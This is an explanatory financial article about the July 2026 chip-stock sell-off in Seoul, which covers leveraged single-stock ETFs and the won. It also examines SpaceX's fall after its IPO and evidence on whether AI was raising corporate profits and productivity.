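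The won rose during the July sell-off, although foreigners who lose confidence in an emerging economy usually sell its currency along with its shares. A dollar bought about 1,540 won in early July and 1,424 on 31 July, a gain of about 8% for the won. It strengthened even on 28 July, when foreigners sold $3.4 billion of Korean shares. A foreign investor with $100 in the Kospi at the start of July had about $84 at the end (77.8 × 1,540 ÷ 1,424), a loss of roughly 16% in dollars, compared with 22% in won.

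Exports may explain part of the won's strength. In the first ten days of July, Korea's chip exports were almost three times as high as a year earlier, and exporters exchange some of the dollars they earn for won. SK Hynix also had $26.5 billion from its American share sale to spend, largely on Korean factories, and may have exchanged some of it for won. The currency market showed no sign of a national crisis like the one in 1997.

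### Borrowed money in Seoul

Some small investors in Korea bought shares with loans from their brokers. If a client can't meet a margin call, the broker sells the shares, usually a few days later. These forced sales rose from 29 billion won on 8 July to 142 billion won (about $95 million) on 9 July, but were still small compared with the trillions of won in shares that foreigners sold on the worst days.

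Leveraged funds were larger. On 27 May, Korea allowed funds with two-times leverage on a single stock, either Samsung or SK Hynix. Officials hoped that investors would switch to them from similar funds in Hong Kong, which would keep money in Korea and support the won. The timing was poor, since the Kospi had crossed 8,000 for the first time the day before. The new funds grew from 4.4 trillion won to 11.9 trillion by 15 July, according to 董 in *韩国重拳收紧个股杠杆ETF*.

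Like other leveraged funds, these have to sell after a fall. For two-times funds of that size, a 14% fall like the one on 28 July would mean

2 × 1 × 11.9 trillion won × 0.14 ≈ 3.3 trillion won

of sales in a single day, about two-thirds of what foreigners sold. The true figure was probably lower, because earlier losses had shrunk the funds, but this was still a lot of selling in just two shares.

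Leveraged funds also lose money when a share falls and then bounces back, because they sell after each fall and so hold less when the price recovers. SK Hynix lost 14.7%, 9.6% and 5.6% on three consecutive days and then rose 29.95% on 31 July. Someone with 1 million won in the shares before the first fall would have had about 946,000 won at the end. In a two-times fund, they would have had about 810,000 won before fees, a loss more than three times as large.

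Korean small investors lost about $38.7 billion on single-stock leveraged funds in a month, according to a Citi estimate reported in *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (Lee, 2026). The losses were painful, but Citi's figure may be too high. The Korean products were worth only about $8 billion in mid-July. Even with the $17 billion Hong Kong fund that tracks SK Hynix, investors would have had to keep adding money on a huge scale to lose so much.

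It is also unclear how far the funds were to blame. Eric Balchunas, who analyses exchange-traded funds at Bloomberg, said that in a market as small as Korea's "the tail can wag the dog more easily". But he also argued that people bought the funds because they already wanted memory shares, so the funds were not the underlying cause of the boom or the fall. The losses support both points. Leverage helps explain why the Kospi fell 10.8% after the American chip index had lost 2.2%, but it can't explain why Sandisk, which had no such fund in Seoul, lost more than half its value in July.

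### What officials and brokers did

Korean regulators began to restrict the funds on 16 July. According to 윤 (2026), in *국내외 레버리지 ETF 예탁금 3천만원·매매단위 20배 상향*, they stopped new listings, banned advertising and raised the minimum deposit for buyers from 10 million won to 30 million won (about $20,000), which had to be in cash. Buyers would also have to take an extra hour of training based on examples of losses. The deposit rule was due to take effect in August, but regulators brought it forward to 31 July.

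After the second halt in two days, the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, called an emergency meeting with the central bank and the financial regulators on the evening of 29 July. They promised to cap the share of a portfolio that an investor could put into the funds, possibly at 20%, and to raise trading costs. Koo had apologised in parliament earlier that day for not examining the products more carefully before they launched. An opposition lawmaker told him that "the country has turned into a casino", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, an early supporter of the funds, angered the opposition further by attributing part of the volatility to small investors' active trading.

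The deposit rule did reduce trading. On its first day, turnover in the leveraged funds dropped to about a quarter of its previous level, even though some of the funds gained around 60%, according to 서울신문's *코스피 사상 최대 ‘17.9%’ 폭등…‘60% 불기둥’ 레버리지 거래대금은 4분의 1토막* (2026). But the rule restricts only buyers. Existing funds must still sell after a fall, and having fewer buyers can make a falling market worse. Ying Xiwen, a strategist at CMBC International, blamed regulators for adding to the swings by encouraging the products and then tightening the rules.

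Officials also wanted the power to lower the funds' multiple in an emergency, as Hong Kong does. A fund's forced selling depends on L(L − 1), where L is the multiple, so a cut from 2 to 1.5 would reduce it from 2% to 0.75% of the fund's assets for each percentage point of the fall, and a cut to 1 would eliminate it. But lowering the multiple also requires selling. A two-times fund with 1 trillion won of assets holds 2 trillion won of exposure and would have to sell 500 billion won of it to reach 1.5. Regulators would need to act before a crash, because these sales would deepen one already under way.

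Most brokers advised investors to hold on. Han said that crashes of this size had usually come with a financial crisis, a war or a burst bubble, and saw few clear signs of any of these. On 29 July, the Japanese investment bank Nomura kept its Kospi target of 10,000 to 11,000, at least 77% above that day's close. JPMorgan's strategist Mixo Das wrote on 31 July that leveraged funds had effectively finished their forced selling. The bank had already made a similar call too early. Around 21 July, a week before the two halts, a headline on the page of *‘잘 나가던’ 코스피, 한 달 새 28%↓…주요국 중 낙폭 최대* (2026), from the Korean news site 이데일리, reported the bank's view that forced liquidation was in its last stage.

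The brokers' main argument was the Kospi's low valuation. According to *KOSPI slides 5% after record surge, while funds rotate to Kosdaq* (Lee, 2026), the index traded at only 5.5 times expected profits at the start of August, close to a record low. But most of those profits were to come from memory chips, and memory shares often look cheapest just before profits fall.

### An emerging-market fall or a chip fall?

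On 29 July, a market's exposure to the chip industry was a better guide to its losses than whether investors class it as emerging. The Kospi lost 6.0%, Taiwan's TAIEX 4.65% and Japan's Nikkei 2.8%, while the CSI 300, a broad index of mainland Chinese shares, lost only 0.5%. If investors had been fleeing emerging markets in general, Chinese shares should have fallen along with those in Korea and Taiwan, and Japan, a rich country, should have lost less.

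Japan's losses also came largely from chip stocks. On 28 July, the Nikkei fell 4%, which left it almost 15% below its June record. Shares in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of NAND storage that had briefly been the country's most valuable company, fell more than 18% that day and had halved in a month. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, fell 2.9%.

Seoul did much worse than Taipei, and chip exposure alone doesn't explain the gap. In the month to 21 July, the Kospi fell by more than 28%, the most of any major market, while 이데일리 describes the declines in the United States and the rest of Asia as slight. One difference is that Taiwan's largest company makes processors, and investors were most worried about memory. Another is borrowing. Frank Benzimra, head of Asian equity strategy at the French bank Société Générale, told 第一财经 that the shares falling most were those where leveraged money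 was most crowded. Jon Withaar, a portfolio manager at the Swiss firm Pictet, saw panic and forced selling in technology shares across Asia, which he thought went beyond investors closing ordinary bets on rising prices.

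## What did SpaceX's fall show about AI stocks?

By 31 July 2026, SpaceX's shares had fallen to less than half the price they reached in the days after their June listing, which was the largest ever. The fall suggests that investors had become wary of companies that spend heavily on AI before earning much from it. Some commentators went further and concluded that the AI bubble had burst. But the public could trade few of SpaceX's shares, and their price had started extraordinarily high. SpaceX buys chips rather than selling them, so its fall is weak evidence about chipmakers' profits.

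### Why a rocket company counted as an AI stock

SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite-internet service that has been its main source of profit. It also became an AI company in early 2026, when it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. It now reports its business in three parts: Space, Connectivity and AI (New Space Economy, 2026). The AI unit, SpaceXAI, develops the Grok models and includes the social network X.

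SpaceX's AI unit accounted for $12.7 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, more than rockets and Starlink combined, and $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion that the company spent in the first quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What's Really Coming Next* (2026).

AI was also central to what SpaceX told investors about its future. The company estimated the total market for its products at $28.5 trillion, not far below the annual output of the US economy. AI software for businesses made up $22.7 trillion of that, or about 80%. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR, 2026) called the projection totally implausible.

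SpaceXAI earns most of its money by renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. That makes it more like a hyperscaler than a software company, and it buys from Nvidia and the memory makers.

### The share sale and the path down

On 11 June SpaceX sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion, as Wang, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX prices record-breaking $US75 billion IPO*, reported. The banks that ran the sale also had an option, known as a greenshoe, to buy 15% more shares at the same price. In a typical sale, the banks sell these extra shares to investors before they own them. If the price then falls, they buy the shares they owe in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company. SpaceX's shares rose, and the banks used the whole option:

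first sale = 555.56 million × $135 ≈ $75.0 billion

greenshoe = 83.33 million × $135 ≈ $11.25 billion

total = 638.89 million × $135 ≈ $86.25 billion

The reported totals of $75 billion and $86 billion therefore differ because only the second includes the greenshoe. SpaceX's statement, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), gives the total as $85.7 billion. The missing half a billion dollars may be a discount for the banks, though SpaceX describes the figure as gross.

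| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price | Compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June (first close) | $161.11 | +19% | – |
| Peak, later in June | $225.64 | +67% | – |
| Low around 21 July | about $120 | −11% | −46% |
| 31 July (close) | $108.37 | −20% | −52% |
| 4 August (close, before results) | $125.33 | −7% | −44% |
| 12 November (close) | $139.94 | +4% | −38% |

The peak comes from Barchart. Fortune (2026) gives it as $211, which may be the highest closing price.

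SpaceX's widely quoted 46% loss runs from the June peak to about 21 July, so it isn't the loss for July alone. Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost a record $772.8 billion in market value between June and July. Its $1.77 trillion valuation at the offer price implies about 13.1 billion shares, so the loss was around $59 a share. If Axios compared the ends of the two months, the price fell from roughly $167 to $108 in July, or 35%.

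Someone who bought at the peak needed a large gain to break even. A 46% loss turns $100 into $54, which then has to rise 85% to get back to $100. After a 52% loss, the price has to rise 108%.

### Can AI be useful and AI stocks still be a bubble?

Peter Schiff, an economist and fund manager who also sells gold, described SpaceX's listing as the peak of the bubble in *A Complete Meltdown Is Coming*, a broadcast of The Peter Schiff Show from that time. The listing had made Musk the first person worth $1 trillion, but Schiff said Musk had essentially no income, whereas John D. Rockefeller had earned the equivalent of $2 billion a year from Standard Oil. Income is a poor test of whether a share is overpriced, because a growing company may reinvest everything it earns. But the comparison does show how much of Musk's fortune depended on profits that SpaceX had yet to make.

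In mid-July, Schiff discussed companies that had once produced plenty of cash and now absorbed it, in The Peter Schiff Show's *The AI Cash Cows Just Became Cash Vacuums*. By 21 July he thought the bubble had probably popped. He wrote on X that AI stocks were a bubble but AI itself was not, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Isn't a Bubble, AI Stocks Are'* (2026). He also noted competition from Kimi K3, Moonshot's cheap new model.

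On 28 July Peter Schiff wrote that SpaceX's listing appeared to have "marked the peak of the AI bubble". He added that AI was real but that overhyped shares had much further to fall. In the post, quoted in Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says the AI Bubble Has 'a Lot More Air'* (2026), he put SpaceX 52% below its high. That implies a price of about $108, but the shares traded at $114.86 that night, 49% below the high. Schiff may have used the day's low. The closing price on 31 July matched his figure.

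The distinction between AI and AI stocks makes economic sense. Suppose an AI service saves a business $100 a month and costs $20 to provide. A single seller could charge nearly $100 and keep almost $80. If five companies sell much the same service, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $20. The business then keeps most of the $100 saving, and the sellers' shareholders get very little. Shares priced for a profit of $80 would collapse even though the service worked as promised.

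This applies best to developers whose customers can easily switch models. Grok 4.5, which SpaceX released in July, ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, within six points of the leader (Tunguz, 2026). Customers therefore had little reason to pay much more for any of the top four models. The argument applies less well to memory makers, at least during a shortage, because building a rival factory takes years, far longer than copying a pricing plan. SpaceX's data centres fall in between. Developers that compete on price still have to rent computing power, and may need more as usage grows, but other companies can build data centres too.

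An investor also can't work out what a share is worth from competition alone. If SpaceX ends up keeping a tenth of the benefit from its AI services, its shares could be far too expensive or quite cheap, depending on how large the benefit is.

Schiff's timing was good for SpaceX, which peaked within days of the June broadcast. It was also close for the wider market, as the Nasdaq Composite had peaked ten days before the listing and the chip index peaked ten days after it. But he had been giving similar warnings for some time. He is best known for predicting the US housing crash before 2008, and he has forecast many other crises since. In May 2026 he said that one shock in the bond market could pop the AI bubble, and advised listeners of The Peter Schiff Show to buy gold, silver and mining shares. An episode of 6 June suggested that the technology crash had finally begun (The Peter Schiff Show,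 2026). Chip shares had lost about 10% the day before, but they went on to set new records that month. Schiff warns so often that sooner or later one of his warnings was bound to come just before a fall. He also sells gold, so he gains when listeners are worried about shares.

### Few shares at first, then many

SpaceX sold less than 5% of the company in June. When so few shares are available, the most enthusiastic buyers can set the price. Sceptics struggle to push it back down because they must find shares to borrow before they can sell short. At the peak of $225.64, trading in only about one share in twenty valued the whole company at almost $3 trillion.

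Sceptics were able to borrow SpaceX shares to bet against the company. The research firm S3 Partners estimated in late July that these bets had passed $26 billion. At around $115 a share, that is about 226 million shares, or roughly 35% of those the public could trade.

Almost everyone else who owned SpaceX shares was under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. Lock-ups reassure new buyers that the people who know the company best are keeping their shares, as Fortune (2026) explains. They usually end after 180 days, and the price often falls as insiders sell. SpaceX chose a more complicated schedule, and the first release came two trading days after its first results. On 6 August, employees and some early investors could sell up to 911.5 million shares, over 40% more than the public already held.

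Webull (2026) lists five smaller releases of locked-up shares between 20 August and 24 October, a larger one after the third-quarter results and another on 8 December. Institutional investors would have to wait until 2027 to sell, and Musk until June 2027.

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said many insiders needed cash because they had pledged their shares to buy things like homes and private islands. Jay Ritter, the economist who studied the long-run returns of new listings, told Axios that the price might dip a little further when the lock-up ended. He added that not all the shares would be sold, and that short sellers would support the price when they bought shares to close their bets. In a well-known precedent, Facebook's shares fell more than 6% when its first lock-up ended in August 2012, to about half their offer price, but later recovered.

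The schedule of share releases had been public since the prospectus, so investors had reason to sell before August. Webull thought this selling probably explained part of July's slide. That cause would be specific to SpaceX and unrelated to what AI will earn. The extra supply did no lasting damage to the share price, which was back above the offer price by 12 November, after most of the releases planned for 2026 had taken place.

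Some commentators thought the listing had hurt other AI stocks directly. John Rapley, a columnist, had warned that giant listings could draw enough money out of the market to cause a correction. His *Did SpaceX puncture the AI bubble?* (2026) asked whether this had happened. Kedrosky believed that investors had sold shares with large gains, especially chip shares, to buy SpaceX, and he expected them to do the same when Anthropic and OpenAI listed.

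The June figures give this idea little support. Chip funds took in about $12 billion in the two weeks to 17 June, which included SpaceX's debut, and the chip index set its record on 22 June. The whole sale was also worth less than 2% of Nvidia's market value. The fall of 5 June fits better, since investors may have been raising cash for the sale a week later, but prices soon recovered.

### A price that left little room for error

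Webull calculated that SpaceX's shares cost nearly 90 times the past year's revenue. SK Hynix, by comparison, sold its American shares at about 5.8 times the coming year's expected *profit*.

A rough calculation shows what buyers at the offer price were counting on. Suppose they wanted a return of 9% a year for ten years, and SpaceX paid no dividends and issued no more shares. Then

value needed in ten years = $1.77 trillion × 1.09¹⁰ ≈ $4.2 trillion

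If investors at that point valued SpaceX at 20 times its annual profit, the company would have to earn about $210 billion a year. For buyers at the peak, it would have to earn about $350 billion. SpaceX was still losing money when it listed.

Musk's target was $1 trillion of revenue by 2030, about 32 times the annualized revenue in the second quarter. Melissa Otto, an analyst at Visible Alpha, told Fortune (2026) that this was "ambitious and remains a show-me story", though possible if growth kept accelerating. Because SpaceX's valuation depends so heavily on distant profits, its price can halve even if investors still expect it to earn $105 billion a year in the 2030s, rather than $210 billion.

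Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in late June that investors were buying the wrong AI stocks, according to *Big Short legend Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI* (Tully, 2026).

### The results of 4 August

SpaceX's first results as a listed company beat analysts' forecasts on almost every measure except spending. Revenue rose 92% from a year earlier to $7.81 billion, against a forecast of $6.93 billion. The loss was 9 cents a share, against a forecast of 26 cents, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). But capital expenditure was $18.4 billion, well above the roughly $13.2 billion analysts had expected.

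The shares had risen 9.4% that day in anticipation of the results. They fell more than 8% after SpaceX reported, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and Barchart reported a fall of 12%. Insiders' shares were due to be released two days later, so the results may not account for the whole drop.

Although SpaceX's shares fell, analysts sharply raised their forecasts of both its profit and its spending (Patra and Kapadia, 2026, *SpaceX postQ*). These reactions are compatible because profit and cash can move in opposite directions for years. When SpaceX buys $18 billion of equipment, the cash leaves at once, but the cost reduces reported profit only gradually, as the equipment ages. Shareholders who expect the company to need more of their money can value the shares less even as profit forecasts rise. They also have to believe that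 the equipment will pay for itself. SpaceX's executives promised that each AI investment would do so within a year, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

The next results gave that promise some support:

| Billions of dollars | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| – of which AI | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Capital expenditure | 18.4 | 19.6 |
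| – of which AI | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Net profit | −0.5 | 4.4 |

The third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). AI revenue nearly tripled in three months, much faster growth than July's share price suggested. The profit calls for more caution, because operating income was only $2.8 billion and the rest must have come from outside the company's normal business. SpaceX was still spending more than twice as much on AI as the unit took in. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* notes that AI revenue came mainly from renting out data centres and so depended on whether a few customers, such as Anthropic, could keep paying.

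### How much can one new listing say?

Before the fall, Rapley had suggested treating SpaceX as an indicator for the whole sector. If its shares kept rising, the AI boom might be entering a new phase, and if they fell, the bubble might have burst. But hot new listings often fall sharply for reasons unrelated to their sector. Suppose, for illustration, that a listing like SpaceX's has a 60% chance of halving from its peak if AI stocks are in a bubble, and a 30% chance if they are not. Someone who had put the chance of a bubble at 50% should then raise it to 67%, and someone who had put it at 20% should raise it to 33%. The fall is evidence of a bubble, but it isn't enough to settle the question.

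SpaceX's fall is even weaker evidence about chipmakers. When SpaceX spent about $5 billion more than analysts expected, much of the money went to companies that supply data centres. The news that hurt SpaceX's shares in August was therefore good for its suppliers' sales, at least in the short run. Suppliers would be hurt if investors became so unwilling to fund such spending that SpaceX and others had to cut orders.

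Fortune reported that in the summer investors marked down Alphabet and Tesla for heavy spending but rewarded Microsoft and Amazon, which were also spending heavily but had accelerating revenue growth. This looks more like investors repricing companies whose returns were still uncertain than losing faith in AI. SpaceX is a better guide to how investors might receive Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have huge computing costs and may sell only a small part of their shares at first.

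Later prices are further evidence against using SpaceX as a gauge for the sector. Its shares rose 29% between 31 July and 12 November, but SK Hynix's shares in Seoul fell 17% between 19 August and 27 October.

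## Were profits from AI arriving too slowly for the prices?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned on 30 June 2026 that AI might take years to raise profits at most of the companies that use it, while investors had priced shares for a quick payoff. Chip shares began their July slide the next day. The evidence supports part of his warning. Profit margins outside the largest technology companies had hardly changed in three years, and economists disagreed over whether AI had made American workers more productive. But Slok did not show how soon investors expected the payoff, and the shares that fell most in July included those of memory-chip makers, which were already profiting from AI.

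### Slok's argument

AI developers and hyperscalers can earn back what they spend only if other companies keep paying for AI, and those companies will expect a return. Slok (2026) therefore wrote that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" of higher profit margins at the S&P 493 (the S&P 500 without the Magnificent Seven).

Slok thinks software companies can add AI to their products almost immediately, but most of the economy will take longer because hospitals, banks, manufacturers and law firms have to redesign how they work and decide how AI may use their data. Ford, for example, hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that worked poorly (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*).

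Slok expected a "painful repricing" if the gains took five years and investors had counted on five months. Companies that saw no quick return would also cut their AI spending, which would reduce AI companies' revenue as well as delay it. He saw an early sign of this in customers' efforts to save on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and developers charge for. DoorDash did this by sending easy tasks to a cheaper model.

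Spending may not fall when tokens get cheaper, because customers may use many more of them. According to another post in Slok's newsletter, Apollo's *The Daily Spark*, companies ran more AI agents, automated more work and spent more overall as tokens got cheaper.

Analysts expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, to more than double over the coming years. On 9 July, Slok (2026) predicted that if this growth came late, the Magnificent Seven would fall and drag down chipmakers, power companies and eventually the whole S&P 500. In the July sell-off, chip shares fell first instead, while Nvidia held steady until the last week of the month and the S&P 500 lost little.

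The weakest part of the argument is the claim about what investors expected. Slok's chart of the gap between expected and actual profits uses made-up values to illustrate the idea, according to its note. The analysts' forecasts in his 9 July post covered several years, so at least those analysts were not expecting a payoff within five months.

The worry was also familiar by then. Axios' *The business of AI's 4 harsh realities* (2026) had warned on 7 June that AI's costs were immediate and any profits would come later. In February, Slok had said that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data (Fortune, 2026). His June post is therefore unlikely to have set off the selling on 1 July, despite the timing.

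### What profit margins can show

A profit margin is profit as a percentage of revenue. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the margin of the Magnificent Seven rose from around 15% to 25%, while that of the other 493 companies stayed near 10%, according to the Bloomberg and Macrobond data that Slok used.

Margins would stay flat if AI did nothing for its users. But they could also stay flat if AI helped every company in an industry and competition forced them all to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose AI saves each company $5 on every $90 of costs, and the AI service itself costs $3:

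| | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every company before AI | $100 | $90 | $10 | 10% |
| A company that uses AI, after prices fall | $98 | $88 | $10 | 10.2% |
| A company without AI, after prices fall | $98 | $90 | $8 | 8.2% |

The margins of the companies that use AI have barely moved, yet each of them would lose a fifth of its profit if it stopped paying for AI. The AI seller collects its $3 whether or not its customers' margins rise, so Slok was wrong that the value of AI companies depends entirely on those margins rising. But competition takes time to push prices down, and until it does, the first companies to use AI should earn more. If the savings had been large and widespread by early 2026, some of them should have shown up in the average margin.

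Small or uneven gains would be hard to see in the average. If companies with a tenth of total revenue had raised their margins from 10% to 12% while the rest stayed at 10%, the average would have risen only to 10.2%. Other changes, such as higher wages or interest costs, could easily hide that.

The S&P 493 also includes technology companies, such as the chipmaker Micron, whose profits had soared. Without the chipmakers, the average would probably be slightly worse, which supports Slok's case.

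The rise in the Magnificent Seven's combined profit margin also does not prove that AI is profitable. When Nvidia sells processors to Microsoft, it records the profit at once, but Microsoft spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. The group's margin can therefore rise before any customer has paid to use those processors.

Later figures look better for American companies as a whole. Profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But these corporations include Nvidia, Micron and the hyperscalers, so the increase may have come mostly from companies that sell AI or the equipment for it.

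### What a delay does to a share price

Profits that come later are worth less today. If investors require a return of 10% a year, then

value today = value if the profits came on time ÷ 1.10^(years of delay)

At a 10% annual discount rate, profits worth $100 today if they arrive on time are worth $100 ÷ 1.331, or about $75, if they arrive three years late. The profits still arrive in full, but they are worth about 25% less to someone buying the share now.

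| Delay | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | – |
| 5 months | $96 | 4% |
| 1 year | $91 | 9% |
| 3 years | $75 | 25% |
| 5 years | $62 | 38% |

The result depends on the return investors require. A three-year delay costs about 21% at a required return of 8%, and 29% at 12%.

The loss is smaller for a company that already earns money from other businesses. If 40% of its value comes from an established business and 60% from future AI profits, a three-year delay in those profits lowers its share price by about 15%. Microsoft and Alphabet are closer to this case than AI developers such as Anthropic, which have no older business.

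A delay can be much more expensive for the owner of a data centre, because processors wear out or become obsolete while the owner waits for customers. Suppose $100 of processors would last six years and bring in $25 a year after running costs. At a 10% required return, that income is worth about $109 today. If customers arrive three years late, the owner gets only the last three payments, which are worth about $47 today. That is 57% less, because half the income is lost rather than postponed.

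It is probably a coincidence that the chip index's 29% fall from its June peak to its July low was close to the loss from a three-year delay. The delay argument applies to shares whose price depends on distant profits, such as SpaceX's. Sandisk's shares cost only 6.4 times expected annual profit in mid-July, so a buyer would get the money back in less than seven years if that profit continued. Investors in memory makers had more reason to fear that high profits would end soon than that they would come late.

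Slok's argument can still apply to memory makers through their customers. If companies cut their AI spending because they weren't seeing results, hyperscalers would eventually order less memory. New memory factories were due to open in 2027 and 2028, so if demand recovered only after that, the shortage might be over and the exceptional profits might not return.

### Has AI made workers more productive?

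If AI helps companies produce more with the same work, productivity rises even if competition passes all the benefit to customers and profit margins don't change. The usual measure, labour productivity, is output per hour worked. All rows of the table except the last come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published its revised third-quarter figures on 8 December.

| Measure for the United States | Period | Growth |
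|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% a year |
| Labour productivity | End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Labour productivity | End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% a year |
| Labour productivity | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Labour productivity in manufacturing | Year to third quarter of 2026 | −0.1% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted | Year to first quarter of 2026 | 0.07% |

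The headline figure in December was more dramatic. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, or about 1.2% over the three months, the fastest growth in six years. The first estimate, a month earlier, had been 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Quarterly figures are volatile and change a lot when revised, so the 2.4% growth over a full year is a better guide. That is clearly faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since 1947.

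#### The case that the gains have begun

Some economists already see AI's effect in these numbers. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued in early 2026 that US productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the country was entering a "harvest phase". Fortune (2026) contrasted his view with Slok's doubts. Brynjolfsson bases his argument on a pattern called the J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology first spends a lot of time reorganising, which produces nothing that statisticians count. If five of a company's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its processes, output per hour may fall by 5% at first, even though the redesign later raises it.

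The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, also found that productivity had moved further above its earlier trend since late 2022, as companies began selling generative AI widely. But the start of that rise is hard to attribute to AI, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and large companies needed time to start using such tools.

#### The case that something else explains the rise

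*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July analysis by Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a different explanation for the rise in productivity. Many employers kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When they later let the extra staff go or stopped hiring, output per hour rose without any new technology, much as a restaurant with ten waiters and work for nine becomes more productive when one leaves.

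Luck tested this by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most. He also tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours or increased their productivity growth.

Total factor productivity is a stricter measure because it also takes account of capital, such as machines and software. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 5%, and wages make up 60% of income. Labour productivity rises by 2%, but

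growth in total factor productivity = 3% − 0.6 × 1% − 0.4 × 5% = 0.4%

The San Francisco Fed publishes a version that also removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. That version grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

Luck gives strong evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024. His evidence is weaker for 2026, because detailed productivity figures for each industry ended in 2024 and AI became much more capable after that. He acknowledged that individual companies could have gained a lot without affecting national figures.

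Luck also pointed out that in a real technology boom, output speeds up as well as productivity. American output grew by about 5% a year between 1995 and 2000, but by only 2.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although the latest quarter was much faster. Part of that 2.6% came from building data centres, which counts as output whether or not they earn a profit. Slok (2026) estimated in *The Daily Spark* that AI investment had supplied about 65% of US economic growth over the previous three quarters, before subtracting imports.

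It may take years to find out who is right. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* points out that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. That uncertainty doesn't justify the share prices Slok worried about, because a J-curve also means that profits come late.

### What companies and experiments found

Executives' reports were more positive than the national statistics. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed surveyed nearly 750 executives, and more than half said their companies had invested in AI. They generally reported higher productivity and expected larger gains during 2026, according to the Canadian bank BMO. The biggest increases were in finance, professional services and other highly skilled work. This conflicts somewhat with Slok's list of slow sectors, which includes banking, insurance and law.

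Executives may be too optimistic, especially when they talk to shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported that the St. Louis Fed studied nearly half a million sentences from companies' earnings calls and found that the enthusiasm in them did not match measured productivity.

Even people who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps. In a 2025 experiment, the research group METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The 19% figure is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of 2026, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

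Other workers became more productive with AI. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved the most.

A real gain of that size may still have little effect on a company's profit. If agents solve 15% more problems per hour, the company needs about 13% fewer hours for the same number of problems. If customer support makes up 5% of the company's costs and its profit margin is 10%, the saving would raise the margin to about 10.6%, before subtracting the cost of the AI. To increase profits by much more, the company would have to make similar improvements in many departments, which is the slow work Slok described.

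#### The 5% figure

An August 2025 report by MIT researchers became a favourite of people who doubted AI's returns. Rogelberg, who calls the study controversial, says its main finding was that only 5% of companies got a meaningful return from their generative AI pilots, the small trials that come before wider use.

That summary makes the results sound worse than they were. The 5% figure referred to AI tools built for a particular business. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So roughly a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and many of the other 95% had never tried one. Employees used general chatbots such as ChatGPT much more widely. The researchers relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and public accounts of about 300 projects, which is too little data for a precise estimate. The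 report is decent evidence that companies found AI hard to adopt in 2025, but it can't show how many were profiting from it a year later.

#### What customers were paying

Sales by AI developers are better evidence of what customers think AI is worth, because customers have to pay. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion, according to the market commentator Jeremy McKeown. Such a rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve rather than a year's actual sales, but $65 billion is very large for a company that sold almost nothing in 2022.

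Revenue on this scale suggests that buyers find AI useful, but it doesn't show whether they profit from it. Some are start-ups spending their investors' money, and others may still be experimenting. Many are technology companies, which Slok agreed could benefit quickly. McKeown also noted comments that the $65 billion had disappointed some investors. That supports Slok on one point, because at least some buyers of AI stocks had expected even faster growth.

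### Slok's view in the autumn

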